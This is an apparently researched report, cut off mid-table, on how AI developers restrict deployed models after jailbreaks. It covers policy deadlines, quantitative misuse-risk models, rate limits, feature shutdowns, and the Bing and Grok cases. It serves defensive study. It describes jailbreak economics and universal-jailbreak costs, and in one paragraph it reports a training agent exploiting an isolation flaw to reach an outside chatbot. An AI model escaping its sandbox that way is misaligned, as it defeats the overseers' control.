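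Anthropic made this type of argument about Fable 5 in June, when it showed that weaker models could reproduce the jailbreak's results. But the extra approval applies only to Risk Reports, so the two executives could use the same argument immediately after a discovery without anyone else's approval.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group advises on whether a model's risks are acceptable. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the company's safety decisions, and the board of its Irish subsidiary oversees risk for EU purposes. 日本時事新聞 reports that any employee may propose that the company publish an incident, and that the Safety Advisory Group settles any disagreement.

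These arrangements suit decisions that can wait for a meeting. Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's governance framework names a person on call who may restrict a live model before senior staff have discussed it. OpenAI does describe response teams and a 24-hour security service, so someone may well have that authority in practice.

### Reporting duties in law

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, applies to the largest developers. In the European Union, companies can follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI wrote its governance framework to satisfy both, so the framework reflects what the company believes they require.

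Under California's SB 53, OpenAI publishes its safety framework and a transparency report on each covered model. It must also report certain critical safety incidents to the authorities. Staff check whether each incident meets the legal criteria and, if it does, report it "within the required deadlines", though OpenAI does not say how many days that allows. Anthropic keeps its arrangements for SB 53 in separate compliance documents, partly because the law defines catastrophic risk differently from Anthropic's own policy.

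The European duty more closely fits a danger found after release. OpenAI keeps a model report for each covered model, which gives its reasons for considering the risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons might fail. If it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined those reasons, it carries out a new risk assessment and updates the report. Further training that changes what the model can do, a riskier use of the model, or a serious incident might undermine them. This is probably the clause that applies when a developer has just confirmed a universal jailbreak.

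OpenAI decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It skips the update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer, or if it plans to release a more capable one in less than a month. The last exception saves work, but the older model may remain in use with an outdated report long after its successor arrives.

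These duties require OpenAI to reassess a model and inform others. OpenAI's summary includes no requirement to have a restriction in place by a given date, but the company's own summary is a poor guide to what a regulator may order.

### Orders from governments and courts

In two prominent disputes of 2026, American authorities used older, more general laws. The June order against Anthropic relied on export controls. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He relied on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The suit concerns how OpenAI tests its models, not what customers do with them.

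According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI answered that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified. At least eight states had already sued the company over harm they attribute to ChatGPT, including dangerous medical advice, and those cases do concern a model in public use.

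A court order could require a company to act even if it had never agreed to. But litigation is slow, and a developer that learns of a jailbreak won't get a ruling within days. The export-control order, by contrast, took effect too quickly for Anthropic to narrow its response.

### The clocks

The published time limits differ mainly in whether they apply to models that customers are using.

| Time limit | What starts the clock | What the company then does | Applies to released models? |
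|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 months | The previous Risk Report | Anthropic publishes a new one | Yes |
| 30 days | Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any it has analysed publicly | It publishes an analysis of that model | No |
| 6 months | The regular review of model reports under EU rules | OpenAI decides whether an update is necessary | Yes, the most capable |
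| Set by law, with no figure in OpenAI's framework | An incident that the law makes reportable | OpenAI informs the authorities | Yes |
| No figure | Anthropic confirms that a jailbreak belongs to the most severe class | It begins preliminary countermeasures | Yes |
| 30 minutes | A highest-priority alert about a model in research | OpenAI staff pause the activity unless they can show that the alert is false | No |
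| 35 seconds | An order to stop a research task | OpenAI's systems cut off the model's output, as 日本時事新聞 reports | No |

Safety frameworks cover the decision to release a model at length. In September, for example, OpenAI judged that its model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, the highest in its Preparedness Framework, and its *Path to Astra* linked that judgement to stronger safeguards for the release. The frameworks contain less about the days after a problem is discovered, as critics sometimes point out. But OpenAI and Anthropic both keep reviewing models after release, and Anthropic issues its Risk Reports on a schedule rather than at each launch.

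Anthropic publishes an analysis outside the regular schedule when it releases a significantly more capable model or identifies a riskier internal one, but learning that an existing public model is more dangerous than it had thought doesn't trigger one. If staff learned this the day after one Risk Report's cutoff date, the policy would in principle let the company wait until the next report, about seven months later, to disclose it. The law might require an earlier report to the authorities, but only if the finding met its criteria.

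Developers have some reason to avoid fixed deadlines for repairs, because nobody knows in advance how long it will take to retrain a classifier, and a rushed team may release a poor patch. Anthropic had a similar problem with its tests. In 2024 it finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month limit, said the delay had improved their quality, and extended the limit to six months to avoid rushed work. The change was reasonable, but it also shows how easily a company can move a deadline it set for itself.

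OpenAI's half-hour rule for research avoids this difficulty because it limits how long a suspicious activity may continue, not how long the repair may take. A developer could make the same kind of promise about a public model, for example by temporarily restricting the affected capability within a fixed time of confirming a serious jailbreak. This would be more disruptive than pausing research because it would interrupt paying customers, and a false alarm would do real damage. Restricting only part of the model would reduce the harm because the rest would stay available. But none of the time limits in the table requires a developer to restrict a public model within a set number of hours or days.

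Publishing a time limit does not ensure that staff meet it. 日本時事新聞 reports that on 20 September an agent in a training exercise exploited a flaw in its isolation to send a question to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but the company took about two and a half hours to stop the work. If the alert had the highest priority, that was far longer than the half hour OpenAI had announced a month earlier. Outsiders could at least compare this response with a published standard, which they cannot do when either company responds to a jailbreak of a released model.

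## Estimating the risk a measure removes and the time available

To set a sensible deadline for restricting a public model, a developer needs a rough estimate of how fast harm builds up after a safeguard fails. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for estimating this. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the paper's example, a hypothetical developer hosts a model that could help an amateur cause large-scale harm, and it has to show that its safeguards keep the added risk below a chosen threshold. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and employs some of the paper's authors, presents the method as one workable approach among several in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*.

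### From red-team results to a yearly risk

The developer first expresses the threshold as a quantity, such as expected deaths or financial damage per year. Specialists then write a set of harmful requests that covers the kinds of help an attacker would need. A red team, which the developer pays to get past its safeguards, tries to get useful answers to these requests. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer).

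Each tester's results form a safeguard evasion cost curve, which plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent getting past the safeguards. If every request needs a new jailbreak, the curve climbs slowly. A tester who finds a universal jailbreak may fulfil no requests for weeks and then all of them in an afternoon.

The developer wants these curves to overstate what real attackers could do. Testers are therefore allowed to buy jailbreaks on black markets and to start with the easiest requests, even though a real attacker would need the answers in a particular order. Testers earn a bonus for getting past the safeguards, and they own no shares in the company because a shareholder would gain from an early release.

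Judging whether the extra effort would put attackers off requires two further estimates. A time-cost curve gives an attacker's chance of success after a given amount of time on the project. A willingness-to-pay distribution describes how much time, rather than money, different attackers would spend before giving up. Experts estimate one time-cost curve for attackers without any AI model and another for attackers with an unprotected model. To get the curve for the protected model, the developer takes the unprotected model's curve and adds the time the red team needed to get past the safeguards for the same number of requests.

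The yearly risk in each of these situations is

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the expected damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) is the distribution of time that attackers invest. The integral averages the chance of success over all attackers. The uplift is the risk with the protected model minus the risk with no model.

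The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose ten people a year attempt an attack that requires 90 answers from a model, and each can use three answers a day. With an unprotected model, they finish after 30 days and then have a 10% chance of success. For simplicity, the chance is zero before they finish and does not grow afterwards. If eight of the ten would persist for 30 days, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.8 a year. Now suppose safeguards add 60 days. The attack takes 90 days, only two people persist, and the expected number falls to 0.2. Without any model, the attack takes 180 days and one of the ten would persist, which gives 0.1. The safeguards therefore cut the model's uplift from 0.7 successful attacks a year to 0.1. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak, the 60-day delay disappears and the uplift returns to 0.7.

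Apart from the red-team results, most of these inputs come from expert judgement. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and concede that some of its assumptions are false. They assume, for example, that an AI model helps an attacker only by saving time, and that safeguards don't change which requests the attacker makes. They suggest choosing pessimistic values to address this, but warn that a developer that overdoes it will keep raising false alarms. They also consider only novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

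### Why bans and patches need their own tests

The developer tests account bans separately from the other safeguards, because banning testers during the main test would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks and make the results vary more by chance. In the main test, the developer tells testers when they would have lost an account, lets them continue and adds a time penalty to their score. A different red team estimates how large the penalty should be by trying to open new accounts past the identity checks. Real attackers could also use illegal methods that the testers can't try. Experts add an allowance for these methods, and the penalty is only as reliable as that allowance.

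Patching distorts a test in another way. The hypothetical developer retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours on the jailbreaks it has found. An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak on Monday morning can use perhaps three answers that day, because the rest of the project happens away from the chat window, and by Tuesday the developer may have patched the jailbreak. A tester, who has no such project to carry out, could fulfil all the requests before the first patch. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer patch during the test after 24 hours or after three fulfilled requests, whichever comes first.

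If testers rarely find a jailbreak, there are too few patches to judge how well patching works. The developer can then make several variations of each jailbreak and give them to different testers, so that it observes the patching process many times. The hypothetical developer patches daily, but only experiments on live classifiers can establish how fast a real developer could patch.

Separate tests also help after release because staff can update one part of the estimate without repeating the rest. If they learn that people can easily fool the identity checks, they can lower their estimate of how long a ban delays someone and recalculate the yearly risk the same day.

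### The grace period

After release, the developer keeps red-teaming the model for as long as it is in use, possibly through a reward scheme for outsiders, and updates its risk estimate as results come in. If the estimated risk is rising toward the threshold, the developer strengthens its safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricts access. It gives itself one month to finish.

If a repair takes a month, comparing today's risk with the threshold is not enough. Suppose the threshold is 100 and the risk is now 60, but it would reach 130 within two weeks if the safeguards collapsed. The developer could then spend the second half of the month above the threshold, even if the repair was on schedule. Clymer and colleagues therefore require the forecast for a month ahead to stay below the threshold even if the safeguards suddenly stopped working. A developer that cannot meet this requirement has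 to respond faster or keep its ordinary risk further below the threshold.

They call the one-month length arbitrary. It stands for a cautious estimate of how long a developer would need to notice the danger and reduce it. They suggest that developers rehearse the response before release.

To see whether a month would be short enough, they simulated a deployment many times. Attackers begin their projects on random dates, and at a chosen moment a universal jailbreak removes the safeguards completely. Attackers partway through a project keep their progress and continue at the speed of someone with an unprotected model. In the published result, the yearly rate of harm is steady before the jailbreak, then climbs quickly and levels off at a higher rate. It crosses the threshold three months after the jailbreak appears, so a developer that responds within one month has time to spare.

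The three-month figure comes from example settings and depends on how long an attack takes. A developer has months to react to an amateur who needs months of work, but almost no time to react to someone who can do serious damage within days. Clymer and colleagues leave these faster threats as an open question. Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 took less than three weeks, which would fit within a month, but a month could be far too long for a cyber jailbreak that works on the first prompt.

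The simulation also assumes that a new jailbreak does not change how many people attempt an attack or when they start. That seems optimistic, since news of a jailbroken model could attract people who would not otherwise have tried. The rate of harm would then cross the threshold sooner.

The three months start when the jailbreak appears, not when the developer finds out about it, so if the repair takes a month, the developer has at most two months to notice the problem. In the simulation, attackers keep what they have learned after the safeguards are repaired, and a real attacker would also keep the answers the model had already given.

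### Delay against precision

A developer dealing with a jailbreak often has to choose between a crude measure today and a better one next week. The following comparison uses invented numbers. In it, a jailbreak causes 100 more units of harm a day than would occur with working safeguards, for 30 days after the developer discovers it.

| Response | Calculation | Excess harm over 30 days |
|---|---|---|
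| None | 30 × 100 | 3,000 |
| Suspend the model after half a day | 0.5 × 100 | 50 |
| Add an over-broad classifier after 2 days, removing 90% | 2 × 100 + 28 × 10 | 480 |
| Use bans and rate limits after 1 day, removing 40%, then a precise classifier after 14 days, removing 95% | 1 × 100 + 13 × 60 + 16 × 5 | 960 |
| Wait for the precise classifier alone | 14 × 100 + 16 × 5 | 1,480 |

The over-broad classifier leaves half as much harm as the plan that ends with the precise classifier. The plan with the precise classifier leaves 960 units of harm, 780 of which accumulate during the 13 days when the developer has only bans and rate limits.

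If a measure removes a share e of the harm and takes d days to arrive, the total harm over 30 days is 100 × (d + (1 − e) × (30 − d)). Improving a classifier from 90% to 95% saves 5 units a day, or 140 over the 28 days that remain after day 2. Each day spent waiting for the 95% classifier adds 95 units. In this example, waiting for the better classifier reduces total harm only if the wait is shorter than about a day and a half. Precision matters more the longer the measure stays in place, because the broad classifier lets through 10 units a day and the precise one lets through 5. Even so, the plan with bans and the precise classifier would take about 126 days to catch up.

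These totals do not include the losses of legitimate users. Suspension leaves the least harm but takes the model away from everyone for the rest of the month, while the broad classifier produces many false positives. The developer can limit both losses by combining the measures. If it suspends the model after half a day, restores it behind the broad classifier on day 2 and changes to the precise classifier on day 14, the excess harm is 250 units and users lose the service completely for only a day and a half. Compared with suspension for the rest of the month, this gives users 28 more days of use but adds 200 units of harm. Whether that is acceptable depends on what a unit is, because 200 deaths are far worse than 200 stolen passwords.

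The table also counts harm only from the day of discovery. If the jailbreak had already been circulating for ten days, every row would include another 1,000 units that no measure could prevent. Suspension would then prevent about 74% of the total harm instead of 98%. Finding the jailbreak five days earlier would prevent 500 units, more than the 430 gained from choosing suspension over the broad classifier. AI Frontiers argues that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell them. Better reporting channels could therefore reduce harm as much as faster engineering.

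A constant 100 units of harm a day suits a threat in which attackers can act immediately. For slower threats the harm builds up gradually, as in Clymer and colleagues' simulation. If it rose evenly from zero to 100 units a day over the 30 days, the broad classifier would leave about 156 units and the plan with bans and the precise classifier about 255. The broad classifier would still leave less harm, but the difference would be about 100 units instead of the 480 at a constant rate. A developer that knows an attack takes months can reasonably spend longer on a repair that blocks fewer legitimate users.

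### Attempts blocked and harm prevented

The percentages are the weakest part of this comparison, because a developer can count the harmful requests that a classifier blocks in a test but not the attacks that would have followed. The two numbers can differ greatly.

Suppose a classifier blocks 95% of harmful requests and an attacker can rephrase a request as often as he likes. If each try has an independent 5% chance of success, he will probably get through within 14 tries. The classifier has then delayed him by an hour, unless bans and rate limits make retrying harder. A weaker classifier can give more protection when an attack needs many separate answers. If an attack needs ten answers, the classifier blocks half of all requests and the attacker gets only one try at each, his chance of obtaining all ten is about one in a thousand.

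*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) expresses the risk of a jailbreak as a function of the computing effort an attacker uses. A single success rate describes the risk at only one level of effort, and determined attackers will use more.

Tests of real models show that jailbreaking has become harder but is still practical. AISI found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. Davies, a co-author of the safety case, says in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours. AISI's testers still got past the safeguards of every system they tried. Seven hours adds little to a project that takes weeks, so in the uplift model it would barely reduce the risk from an attacker with an expert's skill. An amateur might need far longer, or no time once someone posts the method online.

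*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates what an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak with FAR.AI's tools, where universal means that it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. The estimate was $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and more than $14,000 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The $14,000 is a minimum because FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either of those two models, but it assumes a low-effort attacker and is well below the $30,000 that Clymer and colleagues allow a novice.

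Attackers adapt to corrections too. Suppose that in the worked comparison they learned by day 10 how to get half of the blocked harm past the broad classifier. The harm remaining over the 30 days would then be 1,380 units instead of 480, which is more than under the plan that looked worse. If the developer replaced the broad classifier with the precise one on day 14 and the precise one kept working, the total would be 580. An early, crude measure therefore keeps most of its value if a repair follows.

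Some people whom one model refuses will try another, which reduces the harm a restriction prevents. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI-assisted cyberattacks would cause $67.9 billion of harm a year if the public had ordinary API access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview. For a weaker model that cannot complete a simulated attack on a company network, the estimate is $49.9 billion. If everyone shut out of the stronger model moved to the weaker one, a restriction that blocked every attempt would therefore prevent about $18 billion of harm a year, roughly a quarter of the total. Anterola and colleagues chose the inputs themselves as illustrations, so the proportion is only a rough indication of how much switching could matter.

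Skilled attackers may also cause a larger share of the harm than their share of harmful requests. If they send 5% of the requests but cause 40% of the harm, a classifier that stops everyone else and none of them blocks 95% of attempts but removes only 60% of the harm. If this were true of the precise classifier in the table, the plan that relies on it would leave 1,520 units of harm instead of 960.

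The evidence on how harm is distributed among users is limited. Few of the accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse had used its models for the harder stages of an attack, which suggests that the most dangerous users are a small minority. But Anterola and colleagues attribute about 73% of their estimated harm to low-skilled, high-volume crime such as phishing, though they acknowledge that this is a modelling choice. If they are right, a classifier that stops low-skilled criminals removes most of the harm, but if a few experts cause most of it, the developer should put more effort into finding their accounts.

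Staff may also credit a new measure with blocks that would have happened anyway. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026), a study of biology assistants, tested whether an additional safeguard had any effect beyond that of the provider's own controls. Two set-ups using an Opus model appeared to block requests selectively, but the provider's controls accounted for the selectivity in both. The additional safeguard changed the result by −4.3 points in one set-up and not at all in the other. The study does not claim a reduction in biological risk. To estimate how much risk a deployment correction removes, staff should likewise compare results with and without it, keeping all other safeguards in place.

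### Estimates for real threats

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) divides risk into how often people attempt an attack, how likely it is to succeed and how much harm follows, much as Clymer and colleagues do. It relies on structured surveys of experts because there is little historical data. Its companion on cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), covers particular kinds of attack and warns that total cyber risk, which a decision-maker would want to know, is much harder to estimate. Anterola and colleagues compared nine of its scenarios and note that human experts had assessed AI's effect in only one.

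Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports estimates by 46 specialists and 22 generalist forecasters of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median specialist put the risk at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

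On these figures, the precautions remove about nine tenths of the added risk. A developer cannot attribute all of that reduction to its own safeguards, because DNA screening works even against someone who has jailbroken the model. The specialists may also have misjudged the pace of AI. Most expected models to match a leading team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test only after 2030, but the institute found that OpenAI's o3 could already do so in 2025.

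A later survey suggests that the risk of harm does not rise in proportion to how much AI helps with a task. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a randomised trial of how much AI helps people with laboratory work. They predicted that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a large human-caused outbreak would only double. One plausible reason is that an attacker still has to obtain materials and spread the pathogen, which the trial does not measure.

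Anterola and colleagues calculate how strong a restriction would have to be for cyberattacks. They take $1 billion a year as a rough reference, borrowed from California's legal definition of a catastrophe, and divide it by $67.9 billion, their estimate of the yearly harm under public access. Safeguards would therefore have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows. Removing 95% of the harm would leave $3.4 billion a year, more than three times the reference. But the legal figure applies to a single incident, whereas their estimate is a yearly total for many crimes, and their baseline for all cybercrime could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. By their own account, exposure might have to fall to anywhere from a few tenths of a percent to a few percent of the public-access level.

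They also separate a restriction into parts that correspond to different deployment corrections:

exposure = access × capability × throughput × detection failure + leakage

Bans and identity checks reduce access, classifiers and refusals reduce the capability that users can reach, rate limits reduce throughput, and monitoring reduces detection failure. Leakage covers routes around all of these, such as theft of the model's weights. Cutting each of the four factors other than leakage to a third would leave 1/81, or about 1.2%, which meets the target. But if leakage were 2%, no combination of the others could meet it. Multiplying the factors also overstates the reduction if two measures share a cause of failure, for example if a trusted user's stolen account gets past both the identity check and the classifier.

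Anterola and colleagues assume that trusted access, which limits a model to vetted users, would leave low-skilled attackers 0.1% of the exposure that public access gives them, but leave state-backed teams 9%, because such teams can set up front companies or break into approved accounts. Their estimate of harm omits the defenders who use the same model. A restriction that locks out people who repair software adds to the harm, so such calculations overstate the net benefit of a correction.

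Staff won't have exact percentages on the second day of an emergency, but they can work out how wrong an estimate would have to be to change the decision. In the worked comparison, the broad classifier is better than bans followed by the precise classifier as long as it removes more than about 73% of the harm. If staff believe the true figure is between 80% and 95%, they can apply the broad classifier without a more exact estimate. If the figure might be as low as 50%, the classifier could leave 1,600 units of harm, so another day of testing is justified even though the delay would add 90 units if the classifier works as hoped.

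## Capping volume and switching off features or uses

While staff test a new classifier, they can change server settings to lower a rate limit, switch off a tool or close a feature to some users. These changes take hours or days because they require no training. Most of them don't involve judging whether a request is harmful, so they are quick to apply but also affect many people who have done nothing wrong.

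### What a rate limit slows

To enforce a rate limit, the server counts the requests from each account or key and, once the count reaches the cap, rejects any more until the hour or day ends. O'Brien and colleagues write that a developer can cap the prompts that users send, the calls a model makes to other software, the number of people using the model, and the number of applications that other companies build on it. The cap on calls matters most for agents, because an agent may make hundreds of calls for a single prompt.

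A rate limit works best against people who need many attempts. If each jailbreak attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is 9.5% for 100 attempts, 63% for 1,000 and more than 99.99% for 10,000. The table shows this calculation for two daily caps.

| Daily cap per account | Accounts | Tries per day | Chance of success on the first day | Chance within 30 days |
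|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 9.5% | 95% |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 63% | Almost certain |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 1% | 26% |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 9.5% | 95% |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 63% | Almost certain |

Even an attacker with a single account will probably succeed within a month under the looser cap. Cutting the cap to a tenth helps a great deal against that attacker, but opening ten accounts restores the original volume. The value of a rate limit therefore depends on how hard it is to open another account.

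When the chance that at least one try succeeds is small, cutting the number of tries to a tenth lowers it about as much as a classifier that cuts the success rate of each try to a tenth. Doing both lowers it to about a hundredth. For one account capped at 10 tries a day, with a success rate of 0.01% per try, the chance of a success on the first day is about 0.1%.

Real attempts are not independent. The table understates an attacker's chances if he learns from each refusal, and overstates them if he repeats a prompt that the model always refuses. Once he has a prompt that works every time, the cap limits only how many answers he can collect.

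Rate limits also slow automated campaigns, such as fraud that depends on thousands of personalised messages, and bulk extraction, in which someone collects a model's answers to train a rival model. Without a cap, a company that wants a million answers might collect them overnight. With a cap of 500 requests a day per account, it would need 20 days using 100 accounts. The cap doesn't prevent the extraction, but it gives reviewers time to notice 100 accounts behaving alike.

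A cap has no effect on anyone who stays below it. The amateur attacker in the previous section's invented example needed only three answers a day. A cap low enough to stop him, or someone who needs only one working exploit, would make the model useless for nearly everyone else.

Among legitimate users, volume caps mainly affect the heaviest. A company that has built a product on the model may send thousands of customers' requests through one key, so a cap meant for individuals can stop the whole product partway through the day. The developer can exempt such a company if it is already on the list of approved users.

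### Microsoft's turn limits on Bing chat

In February 2023 Microsoft opened a preview of a chatbot in its Bing search engine, built on an OpenAI model. Soon afterwards, on 17 February, it limited each user to 50 turns a day and 5 per session, where a turn is one question and one reply. After the fifth turn the user had to start a new topic, and the system cleared the earlier conversation so that it no longer influenced the model. OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023) recounts that, before the cap, researchers and journalists had made the chatbot "emotional", got it to reveal internal information or confused it.

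Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* explained that very long sessions could confuse the model. According to Search Engine Journal, Bing became repetitive or unhelpful at 15 or more questions. The 5-turn limit kept every session well short of that.

The session cap prevented the long conversations that could confuse the model, whereas the daily cap mainly reduced use, since a user could hold ten short sessions without confusing it. O'Brien and colleagues class session resets as a capability restriction rather than a frequency limit, because clearing the conversation reduces what the model can do with earlier information. The Bing case is therefore better evidence for session resets than for rate limits.

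Microsoft argued that the cap would cause little disruption because the vast majority of users found their answers within 5 turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. But a 5-turn session contains only 10 messages, if a question and a reply count separately. The cap therefore also cut short conversations of more than 10 but fewer than 50 messages, which the 1% figure leaves out.

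Microsoft began to loosen the limits within days. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back* reports that it allowed 6 turns per session and 60 a day from the following Tuesday. According to Digital Trends, that first increase was a response to user interest, and the daily limit rose to 100 turns on 24 February. On 8 March Microsoft raised the limits to 10 turns per session and 120 a day, which its executive Yusuf Mehdi credited to steady engineering progress on quality. Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023) reports that the limits then rose to 15 and 150, and to 20 and 200 by 25 March.

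Within five weeks Microsoft had quadrupled both caps and allowed sessions longer than those that had originally caused trouble. That makes sense only if the chatbot had improved, so the caps probably worked as a stopgap. This was an easy case, though, because the harm was mostly embarrassment and few people had a reason to open several accounts to get around the limit. An attacker trying to build a weapon would have more reason to do so.

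### Switching off tools and features

To browse the web or run code, a model writes a request to use a tool, and ordinary software carries it out. If that software runs on the developer's servers, the developer can disconnect the tool. A jailbreak may still get the model to write the request, but the software won't carry it out. This is an advantage over trained refusals, which depend on the model behaving as its developer intended.

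A developer can't switch off a tool that a customer supplies. For example, a bank's own software may read the model's requests and act on them inside the bank's network, where the developer has no control. The developer could stop the model from writing requests in the format that such software expects, but this would break harmless products along with dangerous ones. It can also ask the bank to disconnect a tool, but it has to rely on the bank to do it.

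O'Brien and colleagues list several other features that a developer can reduce or remove. The developer can shorten the context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once, which makes it harder for an agent to keep track of a long operation. It can stop customers from fine-tuning (retraining a copy of the model on their own data) and withdraw particular copies that have become dangerous. It can also let the model answer questions but not carry out tasks. The server enforces all of these limits, but each one also restricts ordinary users. With a shorter context window, for instance, a lawyer may no longer be able to ask about a long contract as a whole.

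Barring a use is harder than switching off a feature, because the same answer can serve many uses. The developer cannot tell from a question about chest pain whether it came from a student or a hospital's triage system. It can change its usage policy in an afternoon, and honest customers will comply. To enforce the policy against the rest, it must know who its customers are, review what they do and ban those who break the rules. A new rule therefore reduces accidents sooner than deliberate misuse. The developer could also offer a model fine-tuned for one application, but training it takes longer.

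### Regional and age restrictions

A regional block disables a feature for users in a particular country, which the server looks up from their IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. The British media regulator Ofcom reports that people with British IP addresses can no longer create, view or share pornographic content with the image tools of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI.

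Regional blocks are suitable when a law applies in one country but not another. They are much weaker against a dangerous capability, since an attacker can connect through a different country and the harm may cross borders. They would not have solved Anthropic's problem in June either, because an IP address indicates a user's rough location but not their nationality.

To set an age-based limit, the developer has to assign an age to each account, based on the user's declaration, an estimate or a document. The system then applies stricter rules to younger users. Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* reports that OpenAI decided to restrict practical information about weapons and security systems for teenagers using ChatGPT, even when a question shows no sign of violent intent. Teenagers can still ask how to prevent or defuse violence.

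This safety margin depends on who is asking. It will block some harmless questions, perhaps from a teenager who hunts with his family, but adults can still ask them. The age on the account determines which rule applies, as a switch would, but the model or a classifier still has to recognise a question about weapons, and either can make mistakes.

An age limit also fails if one route to the content skips the check. During its investigation of X, the social network that Musk also owns, Ofcom found that accounts without a verified age could in certain circumstances still see pornography that X had placed behind an age gate. X then changed its service. The gap was in the software around the check, so more accurate age estimates would not have closed it.

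### Products that return only a finished result

A developer can also give users the results of a model's work without letting them talk to the model directly. Anthropic announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (21 August 2026) that Mythos 5 now ran inside Claude Security, a tool that scans a customer's code for flaws. The company reasons that a malicious user with direct access can try to steer the model toward an attack, whereas someone who can receive only a patch or a security alert has much less to misuse.

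The customer chooses a code repository and starts the scan. Mythos 5 runs in the background, and the tool returns a list of flaws, each with a standard category, confidence and severity ratings, and a suggested fix. The customer has no text box for asking Mythos 5 for an exploit. Customers who want help applying a fix use whichever models their organisation already uses, and a person must approve every patch. Anthropic is also working with security companies that want to build Mythos 5 into their own products in the same way.

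The restriction comes from the design of the product, so it doesn't depend on a classifier recognising a malicious request. Some risk remains, because an attacker could connect a copy of another company's code and receive a list of its flaws. Anthropic describes the tool as one for scanning code that the customer owns, and Mboizi (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits*, writes that customers must connect the repositories they authorise the model to assess. Neither explains how Anthropic would detect a customer who had no right to the code. The user also still has some influence over what the model sees, because it reads the code they connect. Anthropic says that it and its partners have measures to check that the model stays within its intended task.

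Defenders get much of the benefit, but not all. A professional who wants to prove that a flaw is exploitable needs more than a list, and Anthropic directs such users to its programme for vetted security teams. The results also need checking. Mboizi quotes Nikos Baxevanis, a security engineer at the Ethereum Foundation, who found that in his team's AI-assisted scan, spotting flaws took much less work than telling the real ones from those that only looked real.

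A developer cannot build an output-only product in an emergency. Anthropic brought Mythos 5 to Claude Security ten weeks after the model's release, and the tool needed an interface, a fixed task and its own checks. But if such a product already exists when someone discovers a jailbreak, the developer could suspend direct access and leave the product running. The product's customers would lose much less than Fable 5's customers did in June.

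### Grok's image editing in January 2026

The restrictions on Grok are the fullest public test of how quickly a company can curb a feature and how much harm this prevents. In late December 2025, on the 29th according to The Independent, X began letting users alter real photographs with Grok. Two days later, Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini, and users began asking Grok's public account to undress women and children in photographs. The account posted the results where anyone could see them.

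Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. They analysed 525,000 of the 4.4 million with AI models, checked a selection by hand, and conservatively estimated that 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online abuse, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made more than three million sexualised images, including about 23,000 of children.

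The figure for children is extrapolated from 101 images in the sample, so chance alone could move it by about a fifth in either direction. The group also counted pictures of people in swimwear or underwear as sexualised. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but the estimate is not a minimum, and no court has classified the images. A much lower number would still be very serious.

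X applied its restrictions in steps.

| Date in January 2026 | What happened | What remained possible |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The French government called some of the images clearly illegal | Everything |
| 5 | The European Commission called the output illegal, and xAI was reported to be working on a fix | Everything |
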